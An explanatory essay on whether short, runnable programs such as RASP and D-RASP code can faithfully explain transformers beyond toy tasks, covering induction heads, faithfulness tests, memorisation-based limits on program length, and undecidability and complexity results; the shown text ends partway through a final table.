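# Can Program-Level Explanations of Neural Networks Scale from Toy Tasks to Language Models?

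## What a program-level hypothesis is and what scaling it would mean

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations of neural networks. Training adjusts the numbers inside a network, called weights, until its outputs are good, but nobody writes down the procedure that the finished weights carry out. Researchers try to recover that procedure afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

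A program-level hypothesis is a claim about what a network computes, written as code that anyone can run on any input to predict the network's output. Where the prediction and the output differ, the hypothesis is wrong. Researchers have found short programs that pass this test for small networks trained on one algorithmic task. They disagree about whether the approach can scale to language models, partly because "scale" can refer to several different claims.

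### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. For each position, it holds a vector (a list of numbers) that at first encodes only the token and its position. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector a residual stream, and *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compares it to a memory through which earlier layers pass information to later ones.

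Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head scores how well that position matches itself and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and writes a weighted average of information from those positions into the residual stream. If x holds the residual vectors, one per row, the weights are A = softmax(x W_QK xᵀ) and the head's output is A x W_OV. W_QK determines which positions the head copies from, and W_OV what it copies.

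MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) transform the vector at each position without access to any other position. After the last layer, the transformer converts each position's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities of the next token. To generate text, software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. A pretrained language model is a transformer trained to predict the next token in general text, whereas the small networks mentioned above learn only tasks such as sorting or copying.

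### RASP and Tracr

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror these parts. An elementwise operation changes each entry of a sequence separately, so adding 1 to [0, 1] gives [1, 2]. The select operation takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a test, and marks the keys that pass the test for each query. With keys [0, 1, 2], queries [1, 2, 3] and the test "key is less than query", the first query selects the first key, the second selects the first two, and the third selects all three. The aggregate operation then takes a list of values and, for each query, averages those at the selected positions. With this selection, the values [10, 20, 30] give [10, 15, 20].

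In RASP, an elementwise operation corresponds roughly to an MLP, and a select followed by an aggregate corresponds to an attention head. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many times it can repeat a step. Unlike most Python programs, a RASP program is therefore a procedure that a transformer could carry out.

Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, a compiler that turns a RASP program into transformer weights. It uses an MLP for each elementwise operation, an attention head for each select-aggregate pair, and separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable. Researchers can check their interpretability methods on these networks because they already know the program each one implements.

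Recovering a program from trained weights is harder than turning a program into weights. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) defines a RASP dialect for this purpose, D-RASP, which replaces yes-or-no selection with the graded softmax attention that real transformers use.

### Copying a string in two lines

One of the tasks that Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, gave to small transformers is copying a string in which no token occurs twice, such as a c d b. Two lines of RASP are enough, if keys come first and queries second:

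```
prev = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens)
next = aggregate(select(prev, tokens, ==), tokens)
```

Line 1 stores at each position the token that came just before it. Line 2 takes the current token, finds the position whose stored token equals it, and retrieves the token at that position. To run the program by hand, put the same marker, >, before and after the string:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
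|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | > | a | c | d | b | > |
| Stored by line 1 | none | > | a | c | d | b |

The current token is the second marker, at position 5. Position 1 is the only one that stores a marker, and its token is a, so the program outputs a, which becomes the current token. Position 2 stores an a, and its token is c, so the program outputs c next. Looking up c leads to position 3 and gives d, and looking up d leads to position 4 and gives b. Finally, looking up b leads to position 5, whose token is the marker, and the copy is complete.

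*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes this pattern in language models. Pairs of attention heads in different layers complete sequences of the form [A][B] … [A] with [B]. The first head copies information about the previous token into each position, as line 1 does. The second, the "induction head", attends to the token that followed the earlier A and raises the probability of B, as line 2 does. The rule holds whatever A and B are, so it cannot be a memorised table of common word pairs. Huang and colleagues have since extracted this program automatically from a small transformer trained to copy.

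### A sentence, a circuit and a program

The same behaviour can be explained in at least three forms. One is an English sentence: "the network outputs whatever followed the current token earlier on". Another is a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that suffices for the behaviour, here two heads and the link between them. These forms of explanation differ in which inputs they make predictions about.

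| Input | English sentence | Circuit | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| a c d b | Correct copy | These two heads suffice; the output comes only from running their weights | Correct copy |
| Forty different tokens | Correct copy | Open, if researchers found the circuit on four-token strings | Correct copy |
| a c a b | Unclear, since both c and b followed a | Open, if every test string had unique tokens | A definite output, often wrong |

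In the last row, once the program has output the first a, two positions store an a, and they hold c and b. The program above averages them, which leaves c and b tied. Zhou and colleagues wrote their lookup to take the first match, so it repeats a c forever and never outputs b. The two programs agree on every string without repeats but differ here, so a single test string can show that at least one of them misdescribes a given network. The English sentence fits both programs, so this test could not rule it out.

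Huang and colleagues make a related complaint about circuits. A circuit shows which pathways matter but not what each one computes, and researchers usually find it using inputs of one template and one length. A circuit for copying that is drawn position by position needs connections from the output to every position in the string, whereas the program needs one aggregate, because the relevant pair of tokens could be anywhere. The complaint is weaker for circuits made of whole heads, which researchers can run on inputs of any length. But the prediction still comes from the network's own weights, so a reader could not have worked it out from the diagram.

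### Faithfulness, compactness and two ways of intervening

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reproduces the network's own behaviour, including its mistakes. Huang and colleagues measure it as match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the network give the same most likely next token at every position that counted in training. They accept a program if its match accuracy is at least 90 percent. A program that performs the task better than the network has lower match accuracy, because it doesn't reproduce the network's mistakes. For example, their extracted copying program solved the task on essentially all test strings but matched the network on 94 percent of them.

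Compactness is how short an explanation is, in lines, bits or connections. Making an explanation shorter tends to make it less faithful. The full set of weights, written out as matrix multiplications, is a perfectly faithful program that explains nothing, while a one-line program may be easy to read but wrong half the time. A measure of compactness or faithfulness is therefore of little use without the other.

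Some tests of faithfulness need only inputs and outputs. Zhou and colleagues trained transformers to count from one number to another and proposed a simple procedure: output the start number, keep adding one, and stop at the end number. To check each step separately, they gave the networks random numbers instead of a proper count, a kind of input absent from training. The networks almost always output the start number and added one correctly, but they stopped less reliably. Networks trained on short sequences often missed the end on long ones, and some stopped too early, so the third step did not accurately describe those networks.

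A program can match a network's outputs even if the network doesn't follow the program's steps, so testing the steps requires changing something inside the network. The simplest change is ablation, in which researchers remove a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average value, then check how the network's behavior changes. In a network that copies by the two-line program, ablating the first head should ruin copying, because the second head then has nothing to match against. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such a test in pretrained models. With all their induction heads set to zero, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance at predicting synthetic token sequences, and a 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads at random made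 little difference.

Ablation shows that the behaviour depends on a component. It does not show what the component's output stands for. An interchange intervention tests that, by replacing an internal value with the value it takes on another input. Suppose a network is copying a c d b and has just output a, so that c should come next. Researchers run the same network on d c a e and record what the first head writes at the four letters. If line 1 is right, these are the stored tokens >, d, c and a. They put those values into the first run and leave everything else alone:

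| Letter in the first run | a | c | d | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored token before the swap | > | a | c | d |
| Stored token after the swap | > | d | c | a |

The a is now stored at the letter b, so the program predicts that the network will output b. This is a strict prediction because, without the swap, the first run would output c after a, and the second would output e. If the network outputs c, the swapped values do not play the role that line 1 assigns to them. If it outputs e, they probably contained the answer itself. Researchers call a simpler algorithm a causal abstraction of a network when interventions of this kind have the effects that the algorithm predicts. Some have looked for such algorithms in language models.

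### Three claims about scale

The most ambitious claim is that a program far smaller than a language model's weights would reproduce the whole model's predictions on text in general. Few people who work with RASP defend it. Weiss and colleagues did not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP or any other programming language, and Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that simple RASP programs could express whole language models, because the training data vary so much. The claim is hard to refute as it stands, since a failure to find a short program may only mean that the search was poor. It becomes testable once it specifies a program length and a level of faithfulness. A proof that no program of that length reaches that level would then refute it. Without a proof, it would be strong evidence against the claim if programs became more faithful only by growing, until they were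 nearly as large as the weights.

A more modest claim is that one behaviour of a language model, such as continuing a repeated sequence or adding two numbers, can be written as a short program. Huang and colleagues consider this plausible but don't test it. A single input within the stated range on which the program and the model disagree refutes an exact version of the claim, and a match rate below the agreed threshold refutes an approximate one. If the claim is about how the model reaches its answers, a failed interchange intervention also refutes it, even when all the outputs match. Researchers need to fix the range beforehand, because dropping mismatched inputs after seeing the results can make almost any program fit.

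The claim may also be about a single component, such as an attention head. The direct test is to replace the head with the code and measure how much the model's predictions change on ordinary text. Passing this test would not establish either of the larger claims, because a model may have thousands of heads and MLPs, and even short descriptions of each would add up to a long program.

Induction heads are the best-known candidate, and the evidence on them is mixed. Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence for their role in small attention-only models but mainly correlational evidence in large ones. The later ablations in models of up to 3 billion parameters add causal evidence, though they show only that the heads are necessary on one kind of sequence. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by what it does on repeated random tokens, and they found that some of these heads also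 complete looser patterns in other text, where the earlier token only resembles the current one. To describe such a head correctly, the code would need a measure of similarity instead of the exact equality test in line 2. Sharkey and colleagues note more broadly that a single head often responds to several unrelated things, so a short program may describe one of its functions accurately and miss the rest.

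## The arguments over whether a language model has a short program

Researchers have mostly argued about short programs in language models on general grounds: how much information a model holds, how readable long code is, and whether people share the model's concepts. The case for looking for programs has four premises:

1. Code gives a definite output on every input it accepts, so a hypothesis written as code cannot be vague.
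2. Because the code covers inputs that nobody has tried, it can expose errors, both in the hypothesis and in the network.
3. Researchers can put the code in place of the part of the network it describes and measure what changes.
4. The network, or the part in question, computes something that short code can express.

The case against it denies the fourth premise and doubts that code would help in any case:

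5. Training data are so varied that a program reproducing a language model would have to be very long.
6. A long program is no easier to read than the weights.
7. Nothing guarantees that the network's steps use concepts that people can grasp.

### What a hypothesis gains from being code

A program can return a definite output for every input and still call a function that nobody understands. A D-RASP program, for example, may contain any matrix and any position-by-position function, including a small neural network.

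Bracket matching gives an example of a precise hypothesis exposing errors. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while holding nearly all the weights at zero. They then examined how one of these networks decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to mean a nested list. In code, this is roughly:

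```
depth = mean(1 if token is "[" else 0, over all tokens so far)
output = "]]" if depth > threshold else "]"
```

Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens scores 0.2, and a flat list with one scores 0.1, so the rule gets both right. But if the nested list grows to forty tokens, its score falls to 0.05 and the rule closes it with a single bracket. Stray opening brackets in a comment before a flat list raise the score, which can make the rule close the list with two. Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the mechanism, then produced them in the full network. The long-list error also appeared in ordinary transformers of similar ability. An English summary such as "the network counts how deeply the list is nested" would have given no reason to expect either error.

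Runnable code can replace part of a network because it can take the same inputs and return the same kind of values. But replacing a whole component with code tests only the component's outputs, because the replacement also removes its inner steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a match in outputs behavioural faithfulness and a match in both outputs and steps explanatory faithfulness.

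These are reasons to want a program, but they don't show that any language model contains a short one, so the fourth premise needs separate support.

### Varied data and facts that do not compress

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a similarly short set of rules for Go. Lillicrap and Kording think Go's rules have a heavy tail, meaning that after any small number of them, the remaining rules still hold a lot of information about how to play better. A system that matches people across many tasks should be even harder to compress, because much of what it must know is arbitrary. Their example is balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, are often held by children or clowns, and are red in a famous song. No general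 principle implies these facts, so a full description has to list them.

The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that if a paragraph could explain such a model's behaviour, engineers could probably have built a far smaller one. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in an image, someone would have solved the problem long ago.

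Both arguments are weakest where they infer that short rules don't exist because nobody has found them. People looked for rules of Go and of vision without a trained network to inspect. Lillicrap and Kording allow that an "intermediate language" may one day describe trained networks compactly, though they set a demanding test for it, which is that programmers could use it to write a strong network directly, without training. Decades of failure are still some evidence against short rules. But a program doesn't need to be as short as a paragraph, since a thousand lines of code could be very useful.

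The variety of the data also matters less for narrower claims. For example, a hypothesis about how a model copies repeated text need not cover unrelated topics such as balloons. Hinton's argument does apply to single behaviours, but only to those for which people lack rules, such as recognising pedestrians. It does not apply to sorting or addition, which have well-known rules.

The Go-playing system AlphaZero is also an example of how a short program can explain little. It learned from the rules of its games and a training algorithm, without studying human games. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that both ingredients are simple to describe, yet the trained network is large. In principle, a short program containing the rules, the training code and the starting point for the random numbers can generate the network's weights by repeating the whole training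 run. The network is therefore simple by the standard mathematical measure, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. But someone who reads that program learns how the network was trained and almost nothing about how it chooses a move.

A language model doesn't even have this kind of short description, because the program that generates its weights would have to include the training text. The training text for one model with 8 billion parameters (individual weights) takes up about 7 terabytes, while the weights take up about 32 gigabytes.

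### A minimum length for an exact program

The fifth premise can be roughly quantified. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of random tokens. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a network can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. Each token was one of 2,048 equally likely options and so carried 11 bits of information, which made each 64-token string 704 bits. A trained network gives high probability to the tokens it has memorised, and a standard compression method can use those probabilities to store the strings in fewer bits. The number of bits saved measures how much the network has memorised. It levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter as the researchers added more strings.

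This result sets a lower limit on the length of a program. Let H be the number of bits in the random strings and M the number that the network has memorised. Anyone who has the network can receive the strings in a message of H − M bits. Now suppose that a program of L bits makes exactly the same predictions as the network. A sender could transmit the program followed by the shortened message, which comes to L + H − M bits. No method shortens random data on average, so

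L + H − M ≥ H, and therefore L ≥ M,

apart from a small fixed cost for the decoding software. One network with 6.86 million parameters memorised 25.1 million bits. Any exact program for it must therefore take up at least 3.1 megabytes, however clever the programmer.

The next table repeats the calculation for the model with 8 billion parameters. The lower rate is an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li, which Morris and colleagues cite. The last column assumes 40-character lines at one byte per character.

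| Bits per parameter | Total bits | Minimum size | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 billion | 2 gigabytes | 50 million |
| 3.6 | 28.8 billion | 3.6 gigabytes | 90 million |

Reading the longer program at one line per second, without a break, would take nearly three years. A model with a terabyte of 16-bit weights has 500 billion parameters, which gives 225 gigabytes at the higher rate.

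These figures are correct for a model trained on text only if the text fills the network's capacity with information that can't be compressed further. Nobody has shown this, and experiments on random strings measure only how much a network can hold. If text leaves much of the capacity unused, the shortest program is smaller than calculated. The calculation also extends a rate from networks of at most 20 million parameters to a network 400 times larger.

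The limit also applies only to exact programs. Morris and colleagues note that language models keep much of their usefulness when each weight is stored in fewer than 2 bits. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that gives an approximate program of less than 2 gigabytes. A rougher one could be shorter still, depending on how much of the model's behaviour a few rules can capture before the heavy tail begins.

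*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) contains a theorem that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. "Simpler than the model" here means shorter than the shortest program that computes the same function. A network with millions of weights that only copies strings may therefore have a very short exact program without contradicting the theorem. The theorem doesn't establish how long the shortest program for a language model is.

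### When networks replace memories with rules

One reply to the fifth premise is that varied data can push a network towards general rules. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cites "grokking", in which a network at first seems only to memorise its training examples, then abruptly starts to succeed on new ones after much more training. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time, as though it had replaced a long list with a shorter rule.

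Morris and colleagues found a related change when they trained networks on real text. Once the data exceeded a network's capacity, the network retained less about individual passages and began to predict new text better. With enough data, it completed passages from its training set about as often as passages it had never seen. So a network trained on varied text doesn't have to store the text.

But that does not make the model's program short. Morris and colleagues define generalisation as whatever a model knows about the source of its data, and for text they use another trained model as the standard. Under that definition, a fact that appears in many documents, such as that balloons are made of rubber, can count as generalisation, but an exact program still has to include it.

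### Long programs and missing labels

John Wentworth makes the best-known case for the sixth premise in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. He starts from a textbook causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of these makes the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. Wentworth argues that the diagram seems easy to understand mainly because of its labels. If they were replaced with random strings, every calculation would stay the same, but the reader would no longer know what the diagram is about. In his view, interpreting a system means connecting its internal symbols to things in the world, and a logical or probabilistic model has no advantage over a neural network in that respect.

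This objection only partly applies to RASP programs. In the two-line copying program, a reader who sees `v1` and `v2` instead of the labels `prev` and `next` can still work out what each variable holds, because the inputs are tokens and positions and each operation is precisely defined. D-RASP therefore defines variables in terms of tokens and positions wherever possible. This suits copying, where every variable is a token or a position. But a variable deep inside a language model might stand for sarcasm or the speaker's likely profession, and defining that in terms of tokens could take a very long program.

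A comment under Wentworth's post limits his claim in another way, by size. A method that solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters is plainly easier to understand than a neural network that needs 5,000, but a method with a trillion is no easier to understand than a network with a quadrillion.

Even a small network can translate into a program too long to read. Huang and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to find the most frequent character in a string. Their exact translation of it into D-RASP had 16,201,616 lines, and the program became readable only when they cut it to three lines.

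Yet length alone doesn't make code unreadable. People can maintain programs with millions of lines because they work on one part at a time and rely on short descriptions of the others. The sixth premise therefore holds for long programs without such divisions. The gigabyte estimate doesn't indicate whether a language model's program would have these divisions.

### Concepts that people may not share

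Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposite of the seventh premise the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, and in its weak form, they can understand most of it. The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which affect what a network does but which nobody can translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic interpretability depends on at least the weak form, but they acknowledge that they offer no argument that the principle is true. They also leave the class of systems undefined, so nobody can yet test the principle as stated.

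In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott draw the opposite practical conclusion, but they also call it an assumption that processes humans can understand exist. To support their doubt, they point out that people often can't explain their own choices, such as why they took one parking space and not the next. The comparison is limited because researchers can read every value in a network and change it to see what happens, which a driver can't do with their own brain.

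Part of the disagreement is about what a person may use to understand an explanation. The strong principle allows as much time as the person needs, along with memory aids and other tools. Hendrycks and Hiscott have in mind an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory, so a model could meet the first standard but not theirs.

A short program also isn't necessarily understandable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't obviously help anyone understand it. A ten-line program that depends on an alien concept might be harder to understand than a million-line program that uses only familiar ones. So finding a short program would not be enough to refute the seventh premise.

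*The limited upside of interpretability* raises a further difficulty, which is that some systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no calculation gives the outcome faster than running the system. The essay compares advanced AI to ecosystems and concludes that the most efficient way to predict such a system is to run it in its actual environment. But an irreducible system can still have a short program. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, has only a few rules, yet working out what a large pattern will do generally means running it. Irreducibility would limit what a reader could predict from the code alone, but researchers could still run the code and compare it with the network. A commenter on the essay adds that rough predictions are still possible. For example, someone who knows broadly how AlphaZero works can predict that it will win without predicting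 its moves.

### A short algorithm with a large table

Defenders of programs can accept the estimate in gigabytes and still reply that most of the length may be data. Lillicrap and Kording suggest a division of this kind themselves, into compact principles and incompressible data. Their principles are the network's architecture and learning rules. The reply instead divides the trained network into a procedure and the facts it consults:

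```
answer = table[subject, attribute]
```

One entry might be (balloon, material) → rubber. The line of code is informative even if the table has a hundred million entries, because it predicts that changing this entry will change the answer to every question about what balloons are made of, however it is phrased, but not answers about clowns. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models recall facts this way.

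Under this reply, the whole model still has no short program, because the table counts towards the length. Much of the behaviour is also in the table, where people who read only the algorithm will not see it. Hendrycks and Hiscott object that compressed explanations lose rare cases, which are often where the risks are. A complete table includes those cases, but the one-line algorithm does not show them.

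The division also needs a rule, since any behaviour can be described as looking up the whole input in a table of outputs. An algorithm explains something only if it makes the table smaller. For example, a plain table for adding two numbers from 0 to 999 needs 1,000,000 entries, one for each pair. Column-by-column addition needs only 200, one for each pair of digits with and without a carried 1. To support a claim about a particular network, researchers would also have to show that the network uses those 200 entries as the procedure describes.

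Go is a harder case for the reply than balloons are. AlphaZero's training included no facts about the outside world, so a store of such facts cannot explain the size of its network. If a language model evaluates tone or plausibility the way a Go network evaluates positions, through very many small rules that each help a little, then removing the short algorithm leaves more computation rather than a tidy table of facts. The bits-per-parameter figures measure only the amount of content, so they cannot show whether facts or small rules make up most of it.

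### What proponents grant about whole models

Even under optimistic assumptions, Gao and colleagues expect their own approach to produce extremely large and complicated circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models, because it describes single neurons and connections. Under pessimistic assumptions, they write, such models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". That would limit the prospects of ambitious interpretability work in general, including work with programs.

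Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple RASP program could express a whole language model, but they hope to find smaller programs inside one. They base this hope mainly on induction heads. This is one good example, but the behaviour already had a two-line description, so it is weak evidence about behaviours for which nobody has proposed a program.

They also grant that some networks may rely on rough heuristics for which no short D-RASP program exists. When extraction fails on a network that does badly on longer inputs, they treat the failure as a finding about the network. But they acknowledge that their method can also miss an existing short program, for instance when its simplified version of layer normalisation (a rescaling step inside transformers) changes the network's behaviour. A failed extraction from a language model would therefore not by itself show that the model had no short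 program.

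## What the mathematics says about program length, search and uniqueness

Transformers of one common type provably always have an exact program, though not necessarily a short one. Other results concern how long that program is, how hard it can be to find a shorter one, and why several different algorithms may fit the same network.

### An exact program always exists

Huang and colleagues prove that, under one assumption, every transformer built like GPT-2 has a D-RASP program that gives the same outputs on every input. A fixed procedure produces the program from the transformer's weights. The program's variables also determine the residual stream at every layer, so the program matches the network's internal steps as well as its outputs.

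The assumption concerns layer normalisation, which rescales the residual vector x before each attention or MLP step:

(x − mean) / √(variance + ε) · γ + β

Here γ and β are learned and ε is a tiny constant. The variance depends on the input, so the network divides by a different number each time. The theorem assumes that one fixed factor, γ′, works exactly for all inputs, which leaves (x − mean) · γ′ + β. In practice, a close approximation may be enough. Huang and colleagues cite Baroni and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned language models to satisfy the assumption with little loss of performance. But a program for a fine-tuned model describes that model, not the original.

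The assumption matters because the residual stream is a sum, which starts as a token vector t plus a position vector p. When an attention head scores a pair of positions, the product therefore splits into four terms, where W is the head's matrix W_QK:

(t + p) W (t′ + p′) = t W t′ + t W p′ + p W t′ + p W p′

Each term becomes one `select` line in the program. For instance, the first term compares the two tokens and ignores their positions. The head's output splits in the same way, since a weighted average of sums is the sum of the weighted averages. Dividing by a number that depends on the whole sum would make each term's contribution depend on the other terms.

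Each variable in the program therefore stands for one path through the network, such as "token, then head 2 of layer 1, then head 4 of layer 3". At every position, the variable holds a mixture of tokens, with each entry giving one token's share. This makes it easier to read than the residual vector, which adds all the paths together. MLPs are not linear, so separate contributions can't pass through them unchanged, and the program treats each MLP's output as the start of new paths.

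### How long the exact program is

The number of paths multiplies at every layer. Huang and colleagues give short code that counts the resulting lines, both for the exact translation and for a version that splits each MLP into functions, one for each incoming variable. The split makes the functions easier to interpret but is only approximate in general.

Suppose that a transformer has L layers with H heads each, and let n_l be the number of variables after layer l. The program starts with two variables, the token and the position, so n_0 = 2. In each layer, every head makes a new version of every existing variable, which raises the number from n to (H + 1)n. Splitting the MLP then adds one output for each of these, which doubles the number:

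n_l = 2(H + 1) n_(l−1)

A head also needs one `select` line for every pair of variables and one `aggregate` line for every variable. The split MLP adds (H + 1)n lines. After the last layer, the program needs one line to convert each variable into token scores, one for a constant term and one for the final prediction. The total is

Σ [H n_(l−1)² + H n_(l−1) + (H + 1) n_(l−1)] + n_L + 2,

where the sum runs over the layers from 1 to L. With one layer and four heads, this is 16 + 8 + 10 + 20 + 2 = 56. In the exact version, each MLP adds only one line and one variable.

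| Layers | Heads per layer | Lines in the exact version | Lines with split MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 38 | 56 |
| 2 | 4 | 612 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 4 | 13,606 | 165,616 |
| 4 | 4 | 331,700 | 16,201,616 |
| 12 | 12 | about 1.7 × 10²⁶ | about 6.5 × 10³² |

The last row has the same numbers of layers and heads as GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 model. The count depends only on these numbers, not on whether GPT-2 small satisfies the assumption about layer normalisation.

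These numbers are for one way of writing the program, which is not the shortest. GPT-2 small's roughly 124 million weights take up about half a gigabyte, and a page or two of ordinary code can run them, so the shortest exact program is no longer than the weights and that code combined. If the training text filled the network's capacity, the shortest program would be at least 56 megabytes, at the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured. The translation is so long because it writes out every path separately, reusing the same weights.

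A program exists for a network with random weights as well as for one that has learned a neat algorithm, so the theorem alone is no evidence for any of the three claims about scale. Researchers therefore prune the translated program to look for a much shorter one.

### Translations into logic

Other researchers had already translated transformers into formal logic, where a formula is a statement that is true or false at each position. According to Huang and colleagues, these translations usually create a formula for each dimension of the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and a single dimension usually has no clear meaning. A wider network therefore gets a longer translation, even if its computation is no more complicated.

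The number of lines in a D-RASP translation doesn't depend on the network's width. This is useful because developers often make networks wider than a task requires to make training easier. Huang and colleagues extracted programs of the same form from a 256-dimensional network trained to find the most frequent character in a string and a 16-dimensional network trained on the version of that task with only two characters.

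But a line can contain a very large table. A `select` line that compares tokens with tokens has an entry for every pair in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so one such table has about 2.5 billion entries, roughly 20 times the number of weights in GPT-2 small. Software can store the table compactly as a product of smaller matrices, but a person reading the line would still need to find a pattern in its entries. Counting lines therefore understates program length much more for a language model than for a network with an alphabet of a few letters.

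### Short programs that resist analysis

Even a short program can be hard to analyse. C-RASP is a RASP dialect that counts the positions so far at which a condition holds, then compares the counts. Huang and colleagues prove that it computes the same functions as a restricted form of D-RASP, which has rounded values and no access to positions. In simplified notation, the following program accepts strings of balanced brackets that are nested at most four deep:

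```
depth = count("(") - count(")")
accept = (0 <= depth <= 4 at every position so far) and depth == 0
```

This program is easy to understand, but Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can decide, for every C-RASP program, whether it accepts at least one string. Their proof uses the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers.

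The proof breaks an equation into steps of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z. It then builds a C-RASP program that uses the count of each letter in a string as the value of a variable. For the step x · y = z, a suitably ordered string with three x's, four y's and twelve z's passes, because 3 · 4 = 12. The program accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. An algorithm that could always tell whether a C-RASP program accepts any string would therefore solve Hilbert's problem, which is impossible. The proof needs only programs with two nested levels of counting.

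It follows that no algorithm can always decide whether two C-RASP programs agree on every string. No algorithm can always find the shortest equivalent of a C-RASP program either, because a program that accepts nothing would shrink to one of a few tiny programs, and the result would show whether the original accepted anything. There is also no computable limit, based on program size, on how long a test string may need to be to show that two programs differ. Two hypothesized programs could therefore agree on every string that researchers try and still differ on a longer one.

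These results apply to unlimited string lengths and exact counts. Yang and colleagues study a fragment of C-RASP equivalent to transformers with fixed numerical precision. They prove that strings of length exponential in program size are enough to tell any two programs in the fragment apart, and that some pairs need strings that long. Real computers have fixed precision, and real models have a maximum input length, which for GPT-2 is 1,024 tokens. In principle, someone could therefore compare a program with GPT-2 on every possible input, but the number of inputs has more than 4,800 digits.

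Analysis can still succeed on particular programs. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, built a tool that translates C-RASP programs into a language that existing automatic checkers can analyse. The tool can prove that two programs accept the same strings or produce a string on which they differ. A second part searches for programs by making small random edits, guided by 1,000 labelled example strings. With a limit of 300 seconds, this search found a program that fitted the examples perfectly for 17 of 22 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule).

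For 15 of these, the tool also found a compact program and proved it equivalent to a reference program. The other two were balanced brackets nested at most three or four deep. The search had fit the examples for each in less than two seconds, but the combined search and proof ran out of time.

Jiang and colleagues say the initial search failed on five languages because C-RASP cannot express them. That explanation doesn't fit at least one of the five, the language of strings in which a, b, c, d and e appear in that order, with anything in between. Their own appendix gives a 20-line C-RASP program for this language, so the search missed a short program that exists.

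### Finding a small circuit

Even searching a network for a circuit, rather than a program, runs into a similar problem. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies this search in multilayer perceptrons, treating each neuron as a separate component. One task, for example, is to decide whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the full network on one chosen input.

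This problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit takes only one run, but no known method can find one in polynomial time in every case, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. No such method exists if P differs from NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

The proof builds a network from the puzzle of deciding, given a list of who knows whom, whether there are k people who all know one another. The network has an input neuron, a neuron for each person, a neuron for each pair who know each other and an output neuron. A pair's neuron is active only if the neurons of both people are active, and the output neuron is active only if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons are.

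Suppose k = 3 and the circuit may have at most eight neurons. It needs the input, the output and three pair neurons, which leaves room for three people. Three people form only three pairs, so the circuit must include every pair, and all three people know one another. A fast way to find small circuits would therefore also solve the puzzle, which is NP-complete when k can be any number. The network always has four layers, so the problem remains hard even for shallow networks.

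Adolfi and colleagues classify many other questions that interpretability researchers ask. The table lists some of them.

| Question about a multilayer perceptron | For given inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Do at most u neurons reproduce the output on their own? | NP-complete | Harder still |
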